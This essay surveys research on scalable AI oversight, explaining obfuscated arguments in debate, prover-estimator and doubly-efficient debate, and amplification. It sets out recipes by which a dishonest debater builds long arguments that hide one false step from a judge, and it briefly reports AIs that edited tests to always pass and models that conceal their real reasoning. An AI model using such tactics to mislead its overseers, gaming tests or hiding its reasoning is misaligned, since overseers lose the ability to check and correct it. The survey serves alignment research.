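# Whether obfuscated arguments are a weakness of debate alone or of every method of AI oversight

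## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong conclusion that fails at only a few steps, which neither the party making it nor the party attacking it can identify. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had worked together at OpenAI, described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020. They were testing debate, a method in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge, and people debating physics questions in their experiments had repeatedly produced such arguments. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and they suspected that the problem also limited amplification, a related method with no debaters. This raises the question of whether the weakness is specific to debate or affects any method in which a weaker overseer judges a stronger AI.

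### Overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseer

An AI learns from feedback on its work, so someone or something has to tell good work from bad. In Go, a short program can do this by reading the final board, but many of the tasks people now give AI systems have no such program. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices, most with several plausible options, and some of the rules that matter appear nowhere in its instructions. For example, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper directly. A wrong verdict also affects the AI's later work, because training then pushes it towards whatever fooled the judge. Li and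 colleagues point to slightly misconfigured coding environments where AIs learned to edit the tests to make them always pass, and in some cases went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an older example from Robert Caro's biography of the New York official Robert Moses. Moses drafted state laws in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not realize how much power they were giving him. If a language model drafted the law, very knowledgeable lawyers would have to read the entire text to rule out the same trick, and repeat this for every training example.

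In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that, in Christiano's version, an oversight method should aim to enable the overseer to know everything the model knows. Such an overseer could ask whether a plan has consequences that people would dislike and get a true answer. Barnes was fairly confident that this would be enough to catch a deceptive model, but less sure that it was strictly necessary.

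Researchers have proposed quite different ways of getting a usable verdict from an overseer who is weaker than the AI. Six of them matter here:

- RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards an AI according to what human raters think of its outputs (with an AI as the rater, the name is RLAIF).
- Process supervision rewards each step of an AI's reasoning instead of only the final answer.
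- In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the everyday position of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.
- Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, has AI assistants answer those, and trains a model on the combined result.
- Debate sets two AIs against each other and lets a judge decide who is right.
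- Interpretability-based oversight judges an AI by what researchers can read from its internal computations.

Amplification and the more ambitious forms of debate rely on decomposition, which means splitting a claim into subclaims that together settle it. A judge who could never check the whole claim may still be able to check one subclaim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a piece of software. One AI writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to a single call inside that function, and finally to a claim about which version of a library the production system runs. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code, but the example depends on the reviewer knowing where the problem is.

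### The conditions

Barnes and Christiano were careful about what makes an argument obfuscated, as opposed to merely long or badly written. Their conditions are these:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that no simple search is likely to hit a flaw.
- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. The most the honest debater can truthfully say about any particular step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.
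- Some honest arguments, for right conclusions, look the same to the judge. They are just as long, a few errors would sink them too, and a dishonest critic can say about them exactly what an honest critic says about the bad ones, namely that there is a mistake in there somewhere.

Experts often know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. A physicist may see the answer to a problem almost at once, using concepts that took years to acquire, and then face a thirty-step argument for a different answer, written in steps that a layperson can follow. The physicist's reason for rejecting the conclusion does not depend on those steps, so it gives no hint about which of them are flawed. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts have good grounds for 90% confidence far more often than they can write those grounds down, in reasonable time, as steps that a layperson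 can verify.

An argument counts as obfuscated only if the honest debater also cannot convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have been found. Otherwise the failure to find one would itself be evidence that the argument is sound. That claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know that it is true from having seen many similar problems, but have no way to pass that experience on to the judge.

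Barnes and Christiano considered two signs that might help a judge spot obfuscated arguments by their style. One is that the argument does not follow the reasoning by which the debater reached a belief, but honest debaters also have to rebuild their reasoning because the judge will not accept their shortcuts. The other is that the argument is long and conjunctive, meaning that all its parts have to hold at once, but honest arguments on hard questions are often like this too.

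An argument that fails if any one step is false is harder to check than one that is merely long. Li and colleagues consider a judge who will accept a modelling assumption if most published papers support it. Suppose an AI claims that two thirds of the papers do. If there is in fact no majority, the AI has misreported at least a sixth of the literature, so each paper a critic picks at random from the supposedly supportive ones has at least a one-in-four chance of being misreported. Twenty picks would miss every misreported paper less than once in 300 attempts. Now suppose the AI claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One misreported paper would be enough to overturn the majority, so the critic has to check all 50. An obfuscated argument resembles this second claim, usually with many more steps. Barnes and Christiano accordingly limit trust to arguments that are small enough for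 a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that they could be wrong only if they had many flaws.

### One false step in 1,024

The appendix to Barnes and Christiano's post contains a construction in formal logic that produces such arguments on demand. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks another claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, is 50% likely to be true, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Anyone who accepts both must accept F.

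In logic, an "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the debater's two assertions is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether A is true.

The debater then has to defend each assertion. To defend "A", the debater picks a new 50% claim, B. Barnes and Christiano have the debater assert "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". A judge who grants both must also grant A. The more obvious pair, "B" and "B implies A", would fail because B might be false even though A is true, which would add a flaw to a part of the argument that had none. The truth values of the pair they use are as follows.

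| A | B | B implies A | (B implies A) implies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

If A is true, both new claims are true, whatever B is. If A is false, one of them is false, and B determines which. The debater does the same for "A implies F" with another 50% claim, C. There are now four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false.

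After ten rounds, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at its bottom level, called leaves. Suppose the judge can check any single leaf reliably but has time to check only 20. If the judge picks them at random, the chance of finding the false leaf is 20/1,024, a little under 2%. A critic who tries to guide the judge down the tree has to guess at each of the ten forks which half contains the mistake, and so reaches the false leaf with probability 1/1,024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that an opponent can do no better than guess at random against an obfuscated argument.

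A judge learns very little from checks that find no error. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be good, with no false leaf, or bad, with one. A good argument always passes all 20 checks, but a bad one also passes with probability 1,004/1,024, or about 98%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is bad falls only from 50% to 0.98/(1 + 0.98), or about 49.5%. To lower it to 5%, the judge would have to check around 970 of the 1,024 leaves and find no error.

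The debater doesn't have to write out the whole tree, because a debate follows only one path from top to bottom. Each extra round adds one pair of claims to the debater's work and doubles the number of leaves the judge has to search. With twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 leaves, and checking 20 of them finds the false one about once in 52,000 attempts.

This is an idealised model in which the judge can check a leaf but cannot settle A, B or C. A judge who could settle A would immediately know which half of the tree to search. Real arguments also do not break down neatly into 50% claims, so Barnes and Christiano's recipe for ordinary language is looser. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and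 it should be substantial enough to help the debater's case if the judge grants it when it is false. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a set of false assumptions from which a false conclusion follows easily.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that expanding the entire debate would expose an obfuscated argument as false. Barnes and Christiano accepted this but thought it was little comfort, since decomposition was supposed to make that much checking unnecessary. If it were feasible, no clever protocol would be needed, because both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

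### The RSA-2048 example

A more concrete example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has yet found. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, used the AI model Claude to factor a number from the list in September 2026, but that number has only 896 bits, while RSA-2048 has 2,048. Rumours in late November that RSA encryption had been broken were false (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

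It is easy to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, however, because tests such as Miller–Rabin can establish that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine two debaters arguing over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports that a certain test shows that it does, and proves the test correct by arguing that a lemma is true and that, if it is, the test never errs about composite numbers. The dishonest debater picks some number X and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

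The honest debater knows that at least one of those assertions is false, but a debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Breaking the assertions into smaller ones doesn't help either. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals, claims that each one contains no factor, and divides any interval the opponent challenges into smaller ones. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest argument, by saying that the proof of the primality test has a mistake at some step that is hard to pin down. The only difference is that a step of the honest argument is correct every time someone checks it, while a step of the dishonest argument is wrong in the rare case where the check lands on a factor.

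Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause debate real trouble, because the two arguments are too different in kind. Everyone can see that the dishonest argument depends on a search nobody can carry out, so the honest debater might well persuade the judge that failing to find a flaw means different things in the two cases. When competent people find no error in the proof of a primality test, there probably is none, but their failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is almost no evidence that it has none. A judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on such a search. The example therefore fails the proviso about flaws coming to light and does not meet the full definition. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments did meet it, and they noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

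### Accept both or reject both

Two terms from the theory of proofs describe the judge's problem precisely. A method of oversight is sound if the overseer does not accept wrong answers, and complete if the overseer accepts right answers that the AI has good grounds for. In a debate, soundness requires that an honest critic can beat a dishonest advocate, and completeness requires that an honest advocate can beat any critic. Either property is trivial to get by itself, since an overseer can be sound by rejecting every answer or complete by accepting every answer.

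Suppose a judge, again limited to 20 checks, is given two arguments of 1,024 leaves, one honest and one obfuscated. The checks have a less than 2% chance of hitting the false leaf. If they miss it, the judge sees the same thing in both cases: a long argument, a critic who says there is an error somewhere, and 20 correct steps. So under any decision rule, including a randomized one, the judge's chances of accepting the two arguments can differ by at most 2 percentage points. A judge who accepts the honest argument 95% of the time accepts the obfuscated one at least 93% of the time. In practice, the judge has to either accept both, which gives up soundness, or reject both, which gives up completeness.

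Rejecting an argument whose flaw nobody can find looks like the cautious choice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues make it deliberately. Their debate protocol rejects arguments that depend on small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims, including correct arguments, because it cannot tell them from incorrect ones. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any case that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. That seems right for the 50-of-99 claim. But rejecting fragile arguments also means rejecting correct answers that have no other support, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small enough or robust enough to check. An overseer who rejects fragile arguments gets no help from the AI with those decisions, even when the AI could give the correct answer.

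### Flaws nobody knows and facts a model hides

AI safety researchers also use "obfuscation" to mean that a model conceals something it knows, for instance by writing out innocent reasoning while it acts on other grounds. Barnes had this worry too, and told Filan that it is "kind of a scary position" to face a model that knows many things it is not telling you. In that situation the missing information exists, and the task is to get it out. With an obfuscated argument, nobody knows where the flaw is, so even a perfectly candid author couldn't point to it.

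An obfuscated argument can also involve concealment. In the cases that Barnes and Christiano define, the dishonest debater argues for a conclusion it knows is wrong. A method that made the debater say what it believes about the conclusion would defeat the argument without anyone having to find the flaw. But that would not always be enough, because the recipe for building obfuscated arguments in ordinary language works just as well for a debater that doesn't know whether its answer is true.

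### What decides the outcome

How well a method of oversight handles such an argument depends on its rules, especially those that determine who chooses the argument's structure, who gains by finding the flaw, and what happens when no flaw is found. In the logical construction, the debater defending F also picks A, B and C, and picks them because nobody can settle them. Somebody with no stake in F might also split the question badly, but only by accident. Some flaws can be found, but only with a lot of work, so somebody needs a reason to do that work, and the argument's own author has none. With 20 checks on 1,024 leaves, the flaw in a bad argument goes unfound 98 times out of 100, so the rule for what happens when no flaw is found decides the outcome for nearly all bad arguments.

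## Debate: two AIs argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on a game in which two AIs each answer a question. The AIs then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

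The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to settle. They illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater goes straight to the point it expects to win on, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater loses if it abandons its line of argument for a different one, for example by changing its answer to Hawaii.

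### One branch for the whole tree

The arguments and counterarguments on a question form a tree, usually far too big to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues hoped that a path chosen by two strong opponents would be evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur who can't evaluate the moves can still learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

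In recursive debate, each round examines one part of the previous claim. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, the advocate, claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The advocate must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of the advocate's must be wrong. The other debater, the critic, picks a half with a wrong figure, and the advocate must then split that half in the same way. After ten halvings, they are arguing about a single number, say 1,001, which the advocate says is prime. The judge works out that 1,001 is 7 × 143, and the critic wins. The judge only has to add and test one number for primality to refute a claim about 1,024 numbers, and a range a thousand times larger would take only ten more rounds.

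But the critic had to know at each step which half contained the wrong count. This is easy to work out for numbers up to 1,024 but practically impossible for numbers with 600 digits.

### What a judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

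| Who helps the judge | Debaters' computing power | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | P: the judge can compute the answer |
| one AI | unlimited | NP: the judge can check an answer once someone finds it |
| two AIs in debate | unlimited | PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| two AIs in debate, with cross-examination | unlimited | NEXP: a solution may be exponentially long, and so may the time to check it |
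| two AIs in debate | polynomial | MA: somebody can write a proof that the judge can check in full, with the help of coin flips |

PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, and the prime count for numbers of any length. Barnes and Christiano later added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. That raised the theoretical limit to NEXP. Irving and colleagues called their PSPACE result an analogy and did not expect trainable AIs to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded from it that the judge need not be the limiting factor.

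The more recent *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) supports them on that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, whose length in bits is about log₂ of the number of steps, and then three more bits to check the step itself. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debate can settle essentially all of PSPACE with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They put this at around 20 queries for a million-bit input, which is the logarithm itself. The theorem allows a multiple of that, and their formula gives 43 if the check takes as many steps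 as the square of the input's length. The judge reads very little either way, but somebody still has to find the bad step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI without unlimited computing power could still debate problems whose human-readable versions are exponentially large. The AI would have clever internal representations of these problems and unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the honest debater has only polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class than PSPACE. In practice, this limits debate to arguments short enough for the honest debater to go through from beginning to end.

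They conceded that complaining about being stuck in the complexity class MA might seem "rather academic", but they took the problem seriously because of what had happened when people debated.

### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they set up these debates at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem played the AIs, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The judge did not know the physics. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

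Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers, apparently because of inattention or weak reasoning, so they introduced a screening test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The test was meant to select careful people who would still find the problems hard.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and used words in two senses. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg "its displacement increases", where "its" meant the ice alone when defending that step and the ice with its air when defending another. The team dealt with the dodging by adopting a recursive format. Each argument had a main claim and two to four supporting claims, all within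 250 characters, and the last and narrowest dispute decided the whole debate. They added cross-examination to deal with the double meanings. Because a human debater can't be copied, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions instead.

These changes did not stop obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the dishonest answers to the lower questions together imply the dishonest answer at the top. At the early splits, neither half looks worse than the other, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without inspecting every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

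The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial honest trees for comparison, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The two debaters barely disagreed at the leaves, where the judge has to decide. At most, one was roughly 100% confident in a claim and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

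The 99% figure comes from the logarithmic scoring rule they used, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater's advantage is ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04. If it is false, the honest debater's disadvantage is ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7. A judge therefore favours the honest figure only when at least 98.9% sure of the claim, and few laypeople can be that sure of a statement about buoyancy. In another honest tree, for a problem called "Three bergs", Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one particular node. They thought the debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

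This is good evidence that obfuscated arguments can arise without anyone looking for them, but weaker evidence about how common they are. The trees come from a handful of problems in one subject, and Barnes and Christiano report no success rates for the tactic. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not tested this systematically. The same reader noticed that the honest debater in the tree about the ball had doubted every component equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

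### "There is a mistake in there somewhere"

An honest critic facing the 1,024-leaf argument is in the same position. The critic can only guess at each fork and almost always ends at a true leaf. Under the 2019 rules, the advocate then wins, because an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it.

Reversing that rule would give up completeness instead of soundness, because a dishonest critic could defeat any honest argument of the same size by insisting that it contains an error. Training would then teach debaters that long true arguments lose, whereas the old rule would teach them that long false ones win.

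Letting the critic state probabilities helps less than one might expect. An honest critic can correctly say that exactly one leaf is false and that each has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. But the debate still ends at one leaf. The advocate gives it a 100% chance of being true, the critic gives it 99.9%, and the judge almost certainly finds that it is true.

The critic could instead start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed with a reader that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion would often be based on experience. Debate is a method for checking step-by-step reasoning, and Barnes thought it probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples.

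### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. The advocate writes out the entire argument step by step, predicting what a human would say wherever a step calls for human judgement. The critic points to one step. The judge checks that step, asking a human if necessary, and the result decides the debate.

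An advocate who has to write out all 1,024 leaves gains nothing from spreading the error thinly across them. The critic goes through them one by one, predicting the human's verdict on each, and finds the false one after at most 1,024 checks, while the judge checks only one. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take anyway, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets. Both properties hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper extends the protocol to human judgements that vary between occasions by having the advocate predict the probability of a "yes" and letting the critic challenge that probability.

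The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case where the length is manageable. An AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions such as to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Each study calls for a few human judgements, and the AI can write down its prediction of every one. But an AI may instead answer a question in a few steps, using a rule of thumb it picked up in training. Justifying that rule to a human might take an argument as long as the training data, which would be too long for any debater to write out.

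The natural remedy is for the advocate to write the short version, using its rules of thumb, and expand only the step that the critic disputes. This reintroduces recursion and therefore obfuscated arguments, because the advocate can claim to know answers that neither debater can work out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for the critic to test whether the advocate knows what it claims to know. In the RSA example, the critic multiplies two large primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the advocate which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy claims to know that an interval contains no factor when the critic has put one there, its claims of this sort can't be trusted. The test requires the critic to construct problems together with their answers, which is infeasible for some kinds of problem, such as finding an input that makes a cryptographic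 hash function (a scrambling function designed to be hard to reverse) produce a particular kind of output. The copy might also say "I don't know", which would count against the advocate only if the planted problem were known to be about as hard as the real one.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion and take away the critic's duty to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and argues for the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A round goes as follows:

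1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins. At the bottom, a human judges the claim directly.

The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error if it gets the direction of the error right, and loses points if it gets it wrong. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability and the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the probability the estimator gave a claim and the probability implied by its figures for the subclaims. The prover also earns a reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first guess about the answer.

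Under these rules, the estimator can respond to the 1,024-leaf argument by saying that the conclusion is false and that the error is equally likely to be in any leaf. That gives each leaf a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. The prover must then say that this is too high or too low for some leaf, but it doesn't know which leaf is false either. If it says "too low", it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case, which averages exactly zero. So the prover now gets no reward on average when neither side can find the flaw.

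The main theorem has two halves, completeness and soundness. Completeness covers an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim and whose argument is stable, a condition with a parameter ρ. If the argument has *d* levels of splitting, this prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. Soundness covers every prover, honest or not, and does not require stability. For any prover strategy, some estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover limits the prover's average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error term. A prover can therefore earn more only by answering more questions correctly.

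The parameter ρ measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim rests on three subclaims, any two of which would be enough. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is at most 15%, so ρ is 1.5. If the claim needs all three, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 30%, so ρ is 3.

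This definition dates from July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the others), which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can try to hide a large error by spreading it over the subclaims. Suppose it gives a true claim a probability of zero. To stay consistent, it has to be wrong by at least 1/ρ about one of the subclaims, then by at least 1/ρ² about something one level down, and so on. With three subclaims at each of six levels, there are 729 leaves. If any two of the three subclaims are enough to establish a claim, the estimator is still wrong by about 9 percentage points when the debate reaches a human. If every subclaim has to hold, the error can shrink to 0.14 points,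 or one part in 729. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 11 debates for the first argument and 729 for the second, so the protocol is no better than picking leaves at random in the second case.

The drawback this time is that the protocol loses correct arguments in which everything has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and keep the protocol for fuzzier evidence. Using the older definition, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) argued in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that enough independent pieces of evidence always make a stable argument possible. They also asked whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

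The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one may be wrong. In the proof, the estimator's computing needs grow with 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The estimator must also have access to whatever the prover knows. Irving wrote in the discussion of the 2025 post that a prover that is a stronger or very different model may be able to steer through arguments in ways the estimator can't defend against.

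### A first attempt at training

The soundness half of the theorem proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, repeatedly correcting it wherever the prover could distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.

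In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with small language models. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human at the bottom of each debate. The estimator trained after every batch of debates, with the squared error of its probabilities as the penalty. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

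Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward remained mostly below zero and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims had drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

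Guan and Hou call this a collapse into degenerate strategies and attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to carry out their roles. An estimator that can't tell whether a subclaim is true does best under a squared-error penalty by answering close to 50%, and it can learn little from a prover that can't write coherent subclaims. Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the protocol. They kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so the trial doesn't show how prover-estimator debate would handle an obfuscated argument from a capable model.

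### Barnes's reply

Barnes admired the technical work in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote of "always thinking this was a completeness problem". A judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also ignore honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the physics examples either. The stability condition seemed to rule out any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

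The corrected definition only partly answers this objection. An argument that needs all its parts now counts as stable, with ρ equal to the number of parts, so the theorem covers it. But when ρ is that large, the protocol loses the benefit of recursion, so Barnes seems to be right about the original problem. The protocol still improves on distrusting all long arguments, because an honest prover can win with a very long argument if it has enough redundancy. How useful this is depends on how often true answers have such arguments.

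Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. One is that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up in practice. They may be hard to construct for an arbitrary false claim, and Barnes thought it plausible that the 2020 recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Or debaters may usually be able to support what they know with a compact and stable argument. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. But there are counterexamples, such as an AI that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. It may translate well but be unable to justify its choice of words with an argument a person could follow.

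The other hope is for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. They would find any flaw in the proof of a primality test, where mathematicians have concepts that let them judge a lemma quickly, but they would not find the flaw in the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. A judge who could reliably tell these cases apart could trust a long, fragile argument of the first kind. Barnes expected that even then an AI might know things for which no human-understandable argument exists.

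Experiments are needed to tell whether the first hope is realistic, and Irving thought that the debate experiments since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggested having AIs debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Researchers could then see how often the honest debater finds a stable argument. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a test of whether they get the right answer almost every time, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

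## Amplification: hard questions split into easier ones

Amplification has no debaters, so nobody in it has the job of defending a wrong answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks that are too big for a person to do or to judge, such as designing a transit system. A person comparing two designs might still manage with helpers, by asking one copy of an AI model which design is more useful, another what each would cost, and a third what could go wrong. The model can then learn from the answers that this team produces. The cycle goes as follows:

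1. A person takes a question and asks a series of subquestions. A copy of the model answers each one, and the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers. The team can now work through many more questions without the person.
3. The main model learns to give the team's final answer directly, without splitting the question.
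4. The improved model replaces the old one as the helper, and the cycle starts again.

At first the helpers' answers are random, and the person can only answer easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers, which makes it useful for slightly harder questions, and so on. If every question splits in two, then after ten rounds the model stands in for a tree with 1,024 questions at the bottom. Each round splits a question only once and relies on what the model has already learned for everything below that split, so nobody ever runs the whole tree.

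Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. A short program split the questions, for example turning 40 repetitions into 20 and then another 20. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the problem, while training on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. The toy problems also had no subquestions that the model couldn't learn to answer.

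### The same tree without an opponent

Barnes described debate and amplification to Filan as two ways of using the same tree of subquestions. In the debate about holidays, the judge hears only about passports, because that is where the debaters disagree. With amplification, one copy of the model looks up fares, another looks up climates and a third looks up travel restrictions, and the person weighs all the answers. Each copy only has to answer its own subquestion, whereas a debater answers subquestions in whatever way helps its case.

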